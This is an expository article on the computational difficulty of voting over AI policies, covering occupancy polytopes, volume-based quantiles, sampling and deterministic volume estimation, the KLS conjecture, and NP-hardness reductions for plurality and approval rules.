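# Computational limits on voting over AI policies: counting, volume estimation, manipulation and cheaper substitutes

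## Voting over policies and why it leads to volumes

Social choice theory is the mathematical study of how a group can turn its members' differing preferences into one decision. Researchers now apply its best-known tools, voting rules, to the behaviour of AI systems. People disagree about what such a system should do, yet its developer usually has to choose one behaviour for everybody. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) point out in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* that the standard way of training language models on human feedback already makes this choice implicitly, by fitting a single score to conflicting judgements and treating the conflict as noise.

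Voting would be an open way to choose an AI system's policy, a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation. Many voting rules require each option's rank in every voter's ordering of all the options, but even a small system has more policies than a computer could list. *Policy Aggregation* (Alamdari, Ebadian and Procaccia, 2024) replaces the rank with a volume, the share of all policies that a voter likes less. Some computations with these shares are easy, some are feasible only by random sampling, and some are infeasible.

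### Policies and returns in a small example

Alamdari and colleagues model the AI system's surroundings as a Markov decision process, with a finite set of states, a finite set of actions and, for each state and action, the probability of each possible next state. The agents are the people or groups whose preferences count, not the AI system. They share the same states, actions and probabilities, and differ only in their reward functions, which assign a number to every pair of state and action.

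Suppose an AI system decides each day whether to inspect a warehouse, which is either sound or faulty. If the system inspects the warehouse, it will be sound the next day. Otherwise, a sound warehouse becomes faulty with probability 1/3, and a faulty one becomes sound with probability 1/2. The neighbours lose one point for each day the warehouse is faulty, and the owner loses one point for each inspection.

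A policy for this system consists of two numbers, the chance of inspecting a sound warehouse and the chance of inspecting a faulty one. An agent's return is the average reward per day that the policy earns in the long run. (A common variant gives a reward t days ahead the weight γᵗ, for some γ below 1, and multiplies the total by 1−γ.)

| Policy | Neighbours' return | Owner's return | Sum | Sum with the neighbours' rewards doubled |
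|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inspect every day | 0 | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| Inspect only when faulty | −1/4 | −1/4 | −1/2 | −3/4 |
| Never inspect | −2/5 | 0 | −2/5 | −4/5 |

The obvious way to aggregate is to add up the rewards and pick the policy with the highest total, which here is never inspecting. Doubling the neighbours' rewards makes inspecting only when faulty win instead, even though the neighbours still rank every pair of policies the same way. The outcome therefore depends on the scale of their rewards. Adding a constant to all their rewards would not change it, because every policy's total would shift equally.

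This would matter less if rewards came with natural units, but often they do not. Alamdari and colleagues note that an observer who infers an agent's rewards from its behaviour cannot tell a reward function from the same function doubled, because the same policy is best under both. Economists and philosophers have also long doubted that different people's utilities share a scale. In the paper's five-warehouse simulation, the rule that maximises the sum of returns took almost no account of one agent. The simulation drew the size of each agent's penalties at random, so it shows the damage arbitrary scales can do but gives little evidence of how often real rewards have them.

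An agent's ranking of policies does not change when its rewards double. However, a ranking does not show how strongly the agent prefers one policy to another, so a mild preference counts as much as a strong one. Another way to deal with differences in reward scale is to rescale each agent's returns to a common range before adding them.

### Why a list of policies fails

A deterministic policy always takes the same action in the same state, so with |S| states and |A| actions there are |A|^|S| deterministic policies. The single-warehouse example has four. The simulation has 243 states, because each of five warehouses can be normal, risky or the site of an incident, and six actions, because the system can inspect one warehouse or none. It therefore has 6²⁴³ deterministic policies, a number with 190 digits.

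A list of deterministic policies would also leave out compromises, such as inspecting a faulty warehouse half the time or a third of the time. There are infinitely many such policies, and in an infinite set no policy ranks fortieth from the top. It still makes sense to say that a policy beats 60% of the others if there is a way to measure the size of a set of policies.

### The occupancy polytope

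The most direct measure would use the action probabilities as coordinates, but return is not linear in them. If the system never inspects a sound warehouse and inspects a faulty one with probability q, the neighbours' return is −2/(5+3q). At q = 1/2 that is about −0.308, whereas a linear function would give −0.325, the midpoint between the returns at q = 0 and q = 1.

Other coordinates straighten the curve. The occupancy d(s,a) of a policy is the long-run share of time in which the system is in state s and takes action a. In the discounted variant, as *The Geometry of Nonlinear Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes it, visits count for less the further they lie in the future. Inspecting only when faulty has occupancy 3/4 on waiting in the sound state and 1/4 on inspecting in the faulty state, with zero on the other two pairs. The possible occupancies are the solutions of three sets of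 linear constraints:

- d(s,a) ≥ 0 for every state and action;
- Σ d(s,a) = 1, summing over all states and actions;
- Σₐ d(s,a) = Σ P(s′,a′,s) d(s′,a′) for every state s, where the right-hand sum runs over all s′ and a′, and P(s′,a′,s) is the probability that action a′ in state s′ leads to s.

The last line requires the system to enter each state as often as it leaves it. In the discounted variant, the right-hand side becomes (1−γ) times the probability of starting in s, plus γ times the same sum. In both cases, the solutions form a convex body with flat sides, called the occupancy polytope.

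An agent's return is now a weighted sum of the coordinates:

J_i(π) = Σ d(s,a) R_i(s,a),

where π is the policy, d its occupancy and R_i the reward function of agent i. Return is therefore linear on the polytope. Policies that agent i likes equally well lie on a flat slice, and the slices for different returns are parallel. Finding the best policy for one agent is a linear program, the task of maximising a linear function under linear constraints, which computers solve quickly.

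Representing policies as points preserves everything that affects return. Dividing each occupancy by the total for its state recovers a policy: π(a|s) = d(s,a)/Σ d(s,a′), where the sum is over all actions a′. *Reinforcement Learning with Pairwise Preferences in Long-Term Decision Problems* (2026) proves that a policy produces a given occupancy if and only if it follows this formula in every state with positive total occupancy. The policy can choose any action in the other states, since it never visits them.

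In the warehouse example, inspecting every day and inspecting only when the warehouse is sound both keep it sound for good, so they share one point. The four deterministic policies therefore give three points, and the polytope is the triangle with those points as its corners. *Computing the Exact Pareto Front in Average-Cost Multi-Objective Markov Decision Processes* (2026) proves more generally that, for long-run average rewards, the corners of the polytope are exactly the points given by deterministic policies.

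### From returns to quantiles

The return distribution of agent i, written F_i, turns a return into a share of the polytope O:

F_i(v) = vol{x in O : J_i(x) ≤ v} / vol(O).

Here J_i(x) is agent i's return at the point x. The quantile of a policy π for agent i is F_i(J_i(π)), the fraction of the polytope's volume that the agent likes no better than π. This is also the probability that the agent likes a policy drawn uniformly from the polytope no better than π. "Volume" means size in the polytope's own dimension, so for a triangle it is area.

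This number is closely related to the Borda count from voting theory, which gives an option one point for each option that a voter ranks below it. Halpern and colleagues define the Borda score of a language model's answer as the chance that people prefer it to a randomly drawn alternative. As the return v rises, F_i follows an S-shaped curve, rising faster and faster up to the most common return and then more and more slowly, though in some cases one of these two parts is missing.

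The policy of inspecting only when faulty has quantile 3/8 for the neighbours and 3/4 for the owner. Doubling anybody's rewards changes neither figure, because it changes the value attached to each slice but not where the slice lies.

The quantile does depend on what "uniformly" means. Drawing the two inspection probabilities uniformly between 0 and 1, instead of drawing a point uniformly from the polytope, would lower the neighbours' quantile for the same policy from 3/8 to 1/4. The neighbours' preferences give no reason to favour either method, but the polytope's geometry is more convenient.

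### The three-action triangle

The simplest useful case has one state and three actions, a, b and c. The system never leaves that state, so a policy's occupancy is the probability it assigns to each action. The polytope is a triangle whose corners are the policies "always a", "always b" and "always c".

Consider an agent with reward 1 for action a and 0 for the others. A policy that plays a with probability t gives this agent a return of t. The policies that play a more often than that fill a smaller triangle at the corner "always a". It has the same shape as the whole, with sides 1−t times as long, so it takes up (1−t)² of the area. The rest is the quantile:

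F(t) = 1 − (1−t)².

At t = 1/2 the quantile is 3/4. The even mix of all three actions earns this agent only a third of the highest possible return but has quantile 5/9, because few policies in the triangle play action a most of the time. Such policies are even rarer with more actions. The exponent is one less than the number of actions, so playing action a half the time has quantile 7/8 when there are four actions.

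Now add a second agent who wants only b and a third who wants only c.

| Policy | Returns | Quantiles |
|---|---|---|
| Always a | 1, 0, 0 | 1, 0, 0 |
| Half a, half b | 1/2, 1/2, 0 | 3/4, 3/4, 0 |
| Even mix | 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 | 5/9, 5/9, 5/9 |

The returns add up to 1 for every policy in the triangle, so a rule that adds raw rewards ranks them all equally. Doubling the first agent's rewards makes "always a" the unique winner under this rule, but it doesn't change the quantiles, which differ between policies.

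### Hard problems and good estimates

For the triangle, a one-line geometric calculation gives the quantile. With 243 states, the quantile is harder to derive by hand, so we need to ask how fast a computer could find it.

Computer scientists call an algorithm efficient if its running time is polynomial, meaning that it grows no faster than some fixed power of the input size. P is the class of yes-or-no problems that an efficient algorithm can solve, and NP is the class for which an efficient algorithm can check a proposed solution. In *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (Computational Complexity, 2026), the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow gives the example of finding 300 Facebook users who are all friends with one another. Checking a proposed group is easy, but nobody knows a way to find one that is much faster than trying every group. A problem is NP-hard if an efficient algorithm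 for it would yield efficient algorithms for every problem in NP.

#P-hardness is the corresponding notion for counting. An efficient algorithm for a #P-hard problem could count the solutions of any problem in NP. Counting can be hard even where finding is easy. A fast algorithm can match workers to jobs that they are qualified for, one worker to each job. Counting all the complete matchings means computing the permanent of a table of zeros and ones, and Fortnow recalls in Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026) that Leslie Valiant proved this to be as hard as any counting problem of the kind.

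Computing the volume of a polytope exactly is #P-hard, but a fully polynomial randomised approximation scheme (FPRAS) can estimate it efficiently. An FPRAS is a randomised algorithm that gets within a factor 1±ε of the true value with high probability, in time polynomial in the input size and 1/ε.

All the hardness results assume that P ≠ NP, meaning that some problem in NP has no efficient algorithm. The assumption also covers counting, since counting the solutions to a problem reveals whether it has any. It was still unproved on 3 December 2026, when Fortnow wrote that he believed it but expected no proof in his lifetime. Ten days earlier, Anthropic and OpenAI had each released a proof of an algebraic analogue, VP ≠ VNP, which Aaronson (2026), in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*, describes as a long-standing warm-up for P ≠ NP. The result shows that no polynomial number of additions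 and multiplications can compute the permanent. Ordinary programs can use other operations, and for them the question remains open.

Hardness results are also about the worst inputs. Fortnow observes that even if P ≠ NP, practical solvers could work well on the cases people care about.

### Measuring and choosing

Running a voting rule over policies takes two computations. One measures how an agent ranks a policy, by finding the policy's quantile or the return needed to reach a given quantile. The other finds the winning policy. Either can be hard even when the other is easy.

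With a single agent, a linear program can find the winner, but computing an exact quantile requires computing a volume. Under α-approval, an agent approves a policy whose quantile is at least α, and the most approved policy wins. Alamdari and colleagues prove that finding this winner is NP-hard for every α above 7/8, even when each F_i has a simple formula, so better volume estimation could not remove the difficulty. Volume estimation helps a great deal, however, when the task is to give every agent a quantile of at least q. Once it has converted q into a required return for each agent, a linear program finds a suitable policy or shows that none exists.

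Running times in practice can differ from what the theory suggests. In the warehouse simulation, with up to ten agents, every rule took less than ten minutes on a commercial optimiser, including approval rules with α at 0.8 and 0.9. The slowest step was drawing 500,000 random policies and computing every agent's return from each, which took up to two hours across 20 parallel processes.

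## Measuring how highly one agent ranks a policy

Placing a policy in one agent's ranking requires evaluating the return distribution F_i at the policy's return v. Computing v takes one weighted sum, but evaluating F_i(v) is hard because it requires measuring the fraction of the occupancy polytope's volume where the return is below v.

The geometry is simplest when actions don't affect future states. Suppose a system has 243 states and two actions, accept and refuse, and the next state is always equally likely to be any of the 243. A policy consists of 243 numbers between 0 and 1, where x_s is the chance of accepting in state s. The system spends 1/243 of its time in each state under every policy, so the occupancy of accepting in state s is x_s/243, and the polytope is a 243-dimensional cube. If an agent gets a reward of w_s when the system accepts in state s and nothing when it refuses,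 the return is the average of w_s·x_s over all states. A policy's quantile is the share of the cube in which the sum of w_s·x_s is at most b, where b is that policy's own sum.

### Exact volumes

Martin Dyer and Alan Frieze proved in 1988 that computing this share exactly is #P-hard. According to *Deterministic Volume Estimation of Truncated Hypercubes* (Gunluk, 2026), the core of their proof is a cube with a single flat cut. Computing exact quantiles is therefore intractable in general, even for a system as simple as this one.

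An explicit formula shows where the work comes from. With n states and positive weights, the volume below the cut is

1/(n!·w₁⋯wₙ) × Σ (−1)^|S| (b − w(S))ⁿ,

where S runs over every set of states whose total weight w(S) is at most b. The term for the empty set is the volume that the region would have if the x_s had no upper limit. The other terms remove the parts where some x_s exceeds 1, and correct for removing overlaps more than once. With 243 states there can be almost 2²⁴³ such sets, a number with 74 digits.

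If every weight is 1, sets of the same size contribute the same amount, so the sum shrinks to at most 244 terms. Small whole-number weights also shorten the sum, because many sets have the same total. The hard cases have weights with many digits, and an agent who rated each state from 0 to 10 would never produce such weights.

The shape of the polytope can also make the calculation hard, even without complicated rewards. Dyer and Frieze also proved that computing exact volume is #P-hard for polytopes whose constraint matrix is totally unimodular, which forces every entry to be −1, 0 or 1. Once actions influence later states, the occupancy polytope is generally no longer a cube, and simple rewards no longer guarantee an easy calculation.

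### Plain sampling and the tail

The operator can estimate a policy's quantile by drawing policies at random and counting how many the agent likes no better than that policy. In a random policy for the 243-state system, the x_s are independent and uniform, each with mean 1/2 and variance 1/12. If every weight equals 1, the return therefore has mean 1/2 and standard deviation √(1/(12 × 243)) = 1/54.

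With 500,000 random policies, the standard error of any estimated quantile is at most 0.0007. By the Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz inequality, there is a 99% probability that the estimate of F_i is within 0.0023 of the truth at all returns simultaneously. Neither figure depends on the number of states. Both describe additive error, the difference between the estimate and the true value.

A policy with return 0.6 lies 5.4 standard deviations above the mean. Only about 3 random policies in 100 million do better, so a sample of 500,000 has a 98.6% chance of containing none of them. The estimated quantile is then 1, and the additive error is negligible because the true quantile is about 0.99999997. But a policy with return 0.65, which only about one random policy in 10 quadrillion beats, also gets an estimate of 1. The agent's returns show which of the two it prefers, but the sample doesn't show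 how much higher the second one ranks. A rule that weighs one agent's rank against another's may need that information.

Relative error is the error as a fraction of the true value. The share of policies that beat a return of 0.6 is about 0.00000003, and estimating it as zero is a relative error of 100%. An FPRAS guarantees a small relative error, so applying it to the piece of the polytope above the cut could estimate this share to within 1% of its size. Applying it to F_i(0.6) with the same relative error would be less precise than plain sampling, because F_i(0.6) is close to 1 and the estimate could fall anywhere between 0.99 and 1.01. At the bottom of the ranking, F_i itself is tiny, so the operator can usefully apply the FPRAS to it directly.

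In this example, almost every policy that the agent would consider good lies in the tail. The best possible return is 1, but a return of 0.524 already has quantile 0.9 and a return of 0.543 has quantile 0.99. Other polytopes have a weaker version of this pattern. The returns of random policies always follow a log-concave distribution (one whose density has a concave logarithm), because every projection of a log-concave distribution is also log-concave (Kook and Vempala, 2025, *The Localization Method for High-dimensional Inequalities*). The share of policies more than t standard deviations above the mean therefore falls at least exponentially as t grows.

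Additive error is good enough for checking whether a policy's quantile reaches 0.9, unless the quantile is very close to 0.9. Plain sampling is poorly suited to measuring the share above 0.6, because getting the standard error down to 10% of that share would take about 3.5 billion random policies.

### Reaching the tail in stages

Nested sampling replaces one rare event with a series of common ones. The operator draws random policies and finds a return v₁ that half of them exceed. It then draws new policies uniformly from those above v₁, finds a return v₂ that half of these exceed, and so on. After k stages, the remaining region holds about 2⁻ᵏ of the polytope's volume.

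Three in 100 million is close to 2⁻²⁵, so it takes about 25 stages to reach a return of 0.6. With N independent samples at a stage, the estimate of one half has a relative variance of 1/N, and these variances roughly add across stages. About 2,500 samples per stage, or 62,500 in all, would reduce the relative standard error to 10%.

But each sample now takes more computation. Drawing a policy from the whole cube takes 243 random numbers, but drawing one from a slice of it generally takes a random walk. The walk starts at a policy kept from the previous stage and makes random moves until its position hardly depends on where it began. The best general guarantees require about d² steps in d dimensions, ignoring constants and logarithms. That is 59,000 steps per sample here and 3.7 billion in total. At a return of 0.6, the guaranteed method therefore saves no computation over plain sampling.

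Nested sampling needs less computation than plain sampling when the policy ranks high enough. For a return of 0.65, plain sampling would need almost 10¹⁸ policies, whereas nested sampling would take about 17 billion steps, using 53 stages of 5,300 samples. The computation grows with the square of the number of halvings for nested sampling, but doubles with each halving for plain sampling.

A much faster method is available when states are independent. *Approximately Counting Knapsack Solutions in Almost Linear Time* (Chen, Ma and colleagues, 2026) uses exponential tilting to count rare solutions of a related problem. In the 243-state system, the operator would draw each x_s from a density proportional to e^(1.23x) instead of a uniform one. This favours high values just enough to raise the average return to 0.6, so about half of the draws exceed it. Weighting each draw by the ratio of its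 uniform density to its tilted density removes the bias. About 600 samples then give 10% precision, which would take billions with plain sampling. When actions affect later states, the coordinates are no longer independent, and sampling from a tilted distribution generally requires a random walk too.

### From ratios to volumes

The fairness algorithms of Alamdari and colleagues call a subroutine to compute the volume of a given polytope. The algorithms rely on the first FPRAS for the volume of a convex body, which Dyer, Frieze and Ravi Kannan published in 1989.

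The crude way to estimate a volume is to put the body in a box, draw random points from the box and count hits. In high dimensions there are hardly any. A ball in 20 dimensions fills about one part in 40 million of the smallest cube around it. The Dyer–Frieze–Kannan scheme avoids this by working outwards from a small ball whose volume is known. *Zeroth-order Logconcave Sampling* (2025) calls the technique multi-phase Monte Carlo. In one standard version it has five steps:

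1. Change coordinates so that the body K contains a ball of radius 1 and fits in a ball of radius R, where R is at most polynomial in the dimension d. The change multiplies the volume by a known factor.
2. Let K_j be the part of K within distance 2^(j/d) of the small ball's centre. K₀ is the small ball itself, and after about d·log₂R steps K_j is the whole of K. Stretching K_(j−1) by a factor of 2^(1/d) doubles its volume and covers K_j, so each body is at most twice as large as the one before.
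3. Run a random walk inside each K_j to draw points that are nearly uniform.
4. Count the share of these points that also lie in K_(j−1). This estimates vol(K_(j−1))/vol(K_j), which is always at least 1/2.
5. Multiply the volume of K₀ by the inverses of all these ratios. The intermediate volumes cancel, and the product is an estimate of vol(K).

With m bodies and N independent samples in each, the relative variance of the product is at most roughly m/N. Achieving a relative error of ε therefore takes about m/ε² samples per body. The operator can estimate F_i by computing two volumes, the part of the polytope below the cut and the whole polytope, or by starting from the polytope and estimating the ratio directly, as nested sampling does.

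Ruizhe Zhang (2026), in *Hit-and-Run Mixes as Fast as the Ball Walk*, compares two walks that can do step 3. The ball walk proposes a random point in a small ball around its current position and stays put if the point is outside the body. Hit-and-run picks a random direction and jumps to a random point on the line through the body in that direction. Hit-and-run can make long moves and has no step size to choose.

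Researchers measure the cost of these algorithms in membership queries, each of which asks whether a given point lies in the body. For an occupancy polytope, answering a query means checking the linear constraints. Ruizhe Zhang's *Improved Upper and Lower Bounds for Quantum Convex-Body Volume Estimation* (2026) puts the original scheme at about d²³ queries and the best current bound for ordinary, non-quantum computers at

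Õ(d^3.5 + d³/ε²),

where Õ hides logarithmic factors. The first term pays for the change of coordinates, using a method by Jia, Laddha, Lee and Vempala. The second pays for the ratios. Here Cousins and Vempala replaced the nested bodies with a sequence of widening bell curves restricted to the body. Roughly, √d stages with √d/ε² samples each and d² steps per sample multiply to d³/ε².

For the 243-dimensional cube and an error of 10%, the bound is about 1.7 billion queries if every hidden factor is 1. In general, any randomised algorithm needs at least about d² queries, so it may still be possible to lower the bound.

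Software seldom follows the guaranteed procedure. Banerjee, Bal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the Volume of a Union of Convex Bodies*, report that the walks required by theory are too long to be practical. Practical estimators stop after a fixed number of steps, so they are fast but lose the guarantee. Their estimates may still be good, but the operator has to judge this from experiments, for instance by running longer walks or comparing runs with different seeds.

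Even a guaranteed sampler can be too inaccurate for some purposes. If its distribution may differ from uniform by a probability of up to θ, it may never sample a region that holds less than θ of the volume. Banerjee and colleagues construct families of overlapping bodies for which such a sampler is not enough to estimate the volume of their union. The set of policies that at least one agent ranks above some quantile is a union of this kind.

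### The Kannan–Lovász–Simonovits conjecture

A random walk is slow when its space has a bottleneck. In a dumbbell, for example, a walk that starts on one side may take a very long time to find the narrow bar. A convex body cannot be shaped like a dumbbell, but it can be long and thin, which also slows the walk. The change of coordinates deals with this by making the body isotropic, meaning that a random point in it has mean zero and variance 1 in every direction.

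Kannan, László Lovász and Miklós Simonovits conjectured in 1995 that any surface dividing an isotropic convex body in two has an area of at least c times the volume of the smaller part, with the same constant c in every dimension. Such a body would then have no serious bottlenecks, and its worst flat cut would be as bad as its worst cut of any shape, up to a constant factor. Kook and Vempala trace the conjecture to the analysis of the ball walk.

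The conjecture matters for running times because the number of steps depends on the worst bottleneck. Let ψ_d be the largest value of c that works for all isotropic log-concave distributions in d dimensions, a class that includes the uniform distributions on isotropic convex bodies. Ruizhe Zhang proved that hit-and-run comes within ε of the uniform distribution after

O(d²·ψ_d⁻²·log³(M/ε))

steps. This assumes a warm start, meaning that the density of the starting distribution is nowhere more than M times the uniform density. The ball walk has the same bound up to logarithmic factors.

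Song and Zhang (2026) settled the conjecture on 1 October by proving, in *An O(1) Bound for the KLS Constant*, that 1/ψ_d is at most a constant. Bizeul, Klartag and Lehec (2026) followed with a second proof the same month, in *Presenting a proof of the Kannan-Lovász-Simonovits conjecture*. They built on a criterion from earlier work by Song and Zhang, and credit ChatGPT with most of the proofs and mathematical ideas in their paper.

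Without ψ_d in the formula, both walks need on the order of d² steps from a warm start, apart from logarithms of M/ε. Microsoft Research's *Solving a 31-year-old grand challenge in mathematics* (2026) describes the proof as removing a major theoretical obstacle to understanding how efficient randomised algorithms are. For volume estimation the gain is small, because earlier bounds on 1/ψ_d were already close to constant. The best bound in 2025 was Kook and Vempala's √(log d), which Letwin lowered to the fourth root of log d in 2026. The number of steps depends on the square of 1/ψ_d, so Letwin's bound left an extra factor of √(log d), about 2.3 for d = 243.

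The Õ in the query bound already hid that factor, so the exponents 3.5 and 3 don't change. They come from the d² steps per sample and the number of samples needed for the change of coordinates and the ratios. Lowering them would require a faster walk or an algorithm that needs fewer samples.

### Doing without randomness

A deterministic algorithm would return the same quantile every time it ran on the same input, but it cannot be both fast and accurate if it can only make membership queries. György Elekes gave a short proof of this in 1986. Suppose the body is a ball in d dimensions and the algorithm queries N points. If we replace the ball with the smallest convex body containing the queried points that lie in the ball, every answer stays the same, so the algorithm makes the same queries and returns the same estimate. But the new body fills at most N/2ᵈ of the ball. With a million queries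 in 243 dimensions, that fraction is less than 10⁻⁶⁷, so the estimate must be far off for at least one of the two bodies. A randomised algorithm avoids this problem because nobody can predict which points it will query.

Imre Bárány and Zoltán Füredi sharpened the result in 1987. They showed that a deterministic algorithm making N queries, with N polynomial in d, cannot guarantee an estimate within a factor better than (γd/ln N)^(d/2), where γ is a constant (as stated in Narayanan and Srivastava, 2025, *Deterministically approximating the volume of a Kostka polytope*). This lower bound holds whether or not P equals NP.

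The lower bound does not cover the operator of a voting rule, who can read the constraints of the occupancy polytope as well as make membership queries. But nobody has found a good general method that uses the constraints. For explicit polytopes, Narayanan and Srivastava report that the best known factor for deterministic polynomial-time algorithms is exp(O(d log d)), and they describe achieving even a subexponential factor as an open problem. *Computing Gaussian and exponential integrals in R^n* (2026) likewise calls efficient deterministic algorithms for polyhedra a theoretical possibility, with recent successes for some special polytopes.

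One general reason to expect such algorithms to exist is that many complexity theorists believe BPP = P, meaning that any yes-or-no problem an efficient randomised algorithm can solve also has an efficient deterministic solution. *New ways of studying the BPP = P conjecture* (Chen and Tell, 2023) surveys attempts to prove it. A slightly stronger form of the conjecture would cover volumes. The randomised scheme can distinguish volumes below c from those above 1.01c, and a deterministic algorithm that did the same could be used to approximate the volume by binary search. But a proof of the conjecture might not supply a practical algorithm.

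Ando and Kijima found a deterministic scheme for approximating the volume in the special case of a cube with one flat cut, and also for cubes with a fixed number of flat cuts whose weights are not negative. Gunluk used a different method, which also handles certain curved cuts. Gunluk's simplest algorithm lays a fine grid over the cube and counts the grid points below the cut. The operator could therefore approximate quantiles in the 243-state system without random choices, even if the weights had many digits.

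The counting step uses algorithms for counting how many different selections of weighted items fit into a knapsack of capacity T. Jin, Park and Saha (2026) point out in *Faster Deterministic Approximation for Counting Knapsack* that this is equivalent to counting the corners of a cube that lie on one side of a flat cut. In the 243-state system, those corners are the deterministic policies, which always accept or always refuse in each state. Counting knapsack selections therefore also gives the number of deterministic policies an agent likes no better than a given one, which is the discrete version of the ranking question.

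Exact counting is #P-complete, but it is easy when the weights are small whole numbers. Let S(i,j) be the number of selections from the first i items with total weight at most j. Each selection either leaves out item i or includes it, so

S(i,j) = S(i−1,j) + S(i−1,j−w_i),

where the last term is zero if j is less than w_i. If the 243 weights run up to 1,000, the table has at most about 59 million entries, which an ordinary computer fills quickly. With 20-digit weights the table would be impossibly long.

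Stefankovic, Vempala and Vigoda (2010), in *A Deterministic Polynomial-time Approximation Scheme for Counting Knapsack Solutions*, avoided this by storing capacities in the table instead of counts. Their algorithm records the smallest capacity at which at least a given number of selections fit, using only numbers spaced by a factor of about 1+ε/n. There are 2ⁿ selections in total, so the table has about 0.7n²/ε columns, however long the weights are. For 243 items and an error of 10%, that is roughly 410,000 columns. The running time is about n³/ε, up to logarithmic factors.

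Jin and colleagues reduced the deterministic running time to Õ(n^2.4/ε^1.4). Their algorithm sorts the items by weight and deals them alternately into two halves. Almost every selection that fits then splits fairly evenly between the halves, so the algorithm can skip most lopsided combinations. Chen and colleagues' randomised algorithm is faster still. For any fixed δ above 0, it takes time proportional to n + 1/ε^(1+δ), and its relative error stays small even when only a tiny fraction of selections fit.

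These counting methods have two limits. First, they require nonnegative weights. A single agent can meet this requirement, because swapping the labels "accept" and "refuse" in a state reverses the sign of its weight. Two agents who disagree about a state would need opposite labels, however, and Gunluk shows that even approximate counting can be NP-hard when the signs are mixed. Second, the methods assume that each state contributes separately to the return, which is generally false once actions affect later states.

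Counting deterministic policies can also rank a policy very differently from measuring volume. With equal weights, returns have a standard deviation of 1/31 across deterministic policies and 1/54 across the whole cube. About 1 in 1,000 deterministic policies has a return above 0.6, compared with 3 in 100 million policies in the whole cube.

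## Plurality and approval voting, where finding the winner is NP-hard

Under plurality voting, each agent votes for the option it likes best, and the option with the most votes wins. When the options are policies, an agent votes for every policy that gives it the highest possible return, so the winner is the policy that is optimal for the most agents. Counting the votes for a given policy doesn't require computing volumes. A linear program finds each agent's highest possible return, and the policy gets the agent's vote if it achieves that return.

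Under plurality voting, a policy that narrowly misses an agent's highest return gets no vote from that agent. In the three-action triangle, "always a", "always b" and "always c" get one vote each, and the even mix gets none. When there are many states, agents with different rewards seldom share an optimal policy. In the warehouse simulation of Alamdari and colleagues, the plurality winner was ideal for one agent and ignored almost all the others.

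α-approval lets agents settle for less. An agent approves every policy whose quantile is at least α, so plurality is the special case α = 1. The same condition can take the form of a required return, F_i⁻¹(α), at which the agent's quantile reaches α. In the triangle the required return is 1 − √(1−α). All three agents can have a return of 1/3 at once, so the even mix gets three approvals for any α up to 5/9. From there up to 3/4, a policy that splits its time between two actions can still satisfy two agents. Above 3/4, no policy gets more than one approval.

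Finding the winner takes only a little algebra in this example, but Alamdari and colleagues prove that it is NP-hard in general. Their proofs use reductions, which translate a problem already known to be hard into a vote over policies, so that the winning policy gives the solution to the original problem.

### From independent sets to plurality

An independent set in a graph is a set of vertices with no edge between any two of them. If the vertices are people and the edges are quarrels, it is a group that could share a table. Finding the largest independent set is NP-hard. To turn a graph into a vote over policies, Alamdari and colleagues make three changes:

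- Each edge becomes a state with two actions, one for each vertex at its ends.
- Each vertex becomes an agent, with a reward of 1 whenever the system takes that vertex's action and 0 otherwise.
- The next state is equally likely to be any of the states, whatever the system does.

A policy is optimal for an agent only if it takes the agent's action with certainty in every state where that action is available. Two agents whose vertices share an edge can't vote for the same policy, because that policy would have to take two different actions with certainty in the edge's state. The voters for any policy therefore form an independent set.

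Conversely, no state offers the actions of two members of an independent set, so a policy can take a member's action wherever one is available. Every member then votes for this policy. The highest number of votes any policy can get is therefore the size of the largest independent set.

Take a graph with three vertices and two edges, 1–2 and 2–3. It gives two states and three agents, and there are four deterministic policies:

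| Action in state 1–2 | Action in state 2–3 | Voters |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | Agent 1 |
| 1 | 3 | Agents 1 and 3 |
| 2 | 2 | Agent 2 |
| 2 | 3 | Agent 3 |

The winning policy takes action 1 in the first state and action 3 in the second, and its voters form the largest independent set. Randomising doesn't help, because a policy that tosses a coin in state 1–2 is optimal for neither agent 1 nor agent 2.

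Because the two problems have the same optimum, limits on approximating one carry over to the other. Alamdari and colleagues conclude that, unless P = NP, no efficient algorithm can always find a policy with at least 1/n^(1/2−ε) of the maximum number of votes, where n is the number of agents and ε is any fixed number between 0 and 1. This limit comes from a theorem about independent sets that Johan Håstad published in 1999. Håstad also proved a stronger limit of 1/n^(1−ε), but under an assumption about randomised algorithms that might be false even if P ≠ NP.

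David Zuckerman removed that assumption in *Linear Degree Extractors and the Inapproximability of Max Clique and Chromatic Number* (2007) by proving that approximating the largest clique to within a factor of n^(1−ε) is NP-hard. A clique is a set of vertices in which every pair shares an edge. Removing every edge of a graph and joining every pair that had no edge turns its cliques into independent sets and keeps the number of vertices the same. Since the reduction creates one agent per vertex, the stronger limit also applies to plurality, assuming only that P ≠ NP.

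A guarantee of 1/n is trivial, because any agent's optimal policy gets at least one vote and no policy can get more than n. For large n, then, no efficient algorithm can guarantee much more than we would get by picking one agent and using that agent's optimal policy.

### From MAX-2SAT to approval

The construction stops working when α is below 1. At α = 1, an agent whose vertex has 100 edges votes for a policy only if it takes the agent's preferred action every time in all 100 states. At α = 0.9, the same agent approves any policy that takes that action at least about 54% of the time in those states, because the returns of random policies cluster tightly around 50%. Neighbours in the graph then hardly conflict, so Alamdari and colleagues use agents who each care about only two states.

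They start from MAX-2SAT. Given a list of clauses such as "x or y" and "x or not z", the task is to set each variable to true or false so that as many clauses as possible hold. A fast algorithm can check whether all the clauses can hold at once, but Garey, Johnson and Stockmeyer proved in 1976 that finding the maximum number is NP-hard.

Each variable becomes a state with two actions, True and False, and the next state is again random. The clause "x or y" holds when both variables are true, only x is true, or only y is true. Each of these three cases becomes an agent, with a reward of 1 for each of the two actions that match the case and 0 for all others.

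Let v₁ and v₂ be the probabilities with which a policy takes an agent's preferred action in its two states. Apart from a constant factor, the agent's return is v = v₁ + v₂. In a random policy, v₁ and v₂ are independent and uniform between 0 and 1, so the agent's quantile is an area in a unit square. For v between 1 and 2, the policies with a higher return fill a right-angled triangle in the corner, with two sides of length 2−v. Hence

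F(v) = 1 − (2−v)²/2,

and for v below 1 the formula is v²/2.

At v = 3/2 the corner triangle has area 1/8, so the quantile is 7/8. If α is above 7/8, the agent approves only if v₁ + v₂ is above 3/2. Neither probability can be more than 1, so both must be above 1/2.

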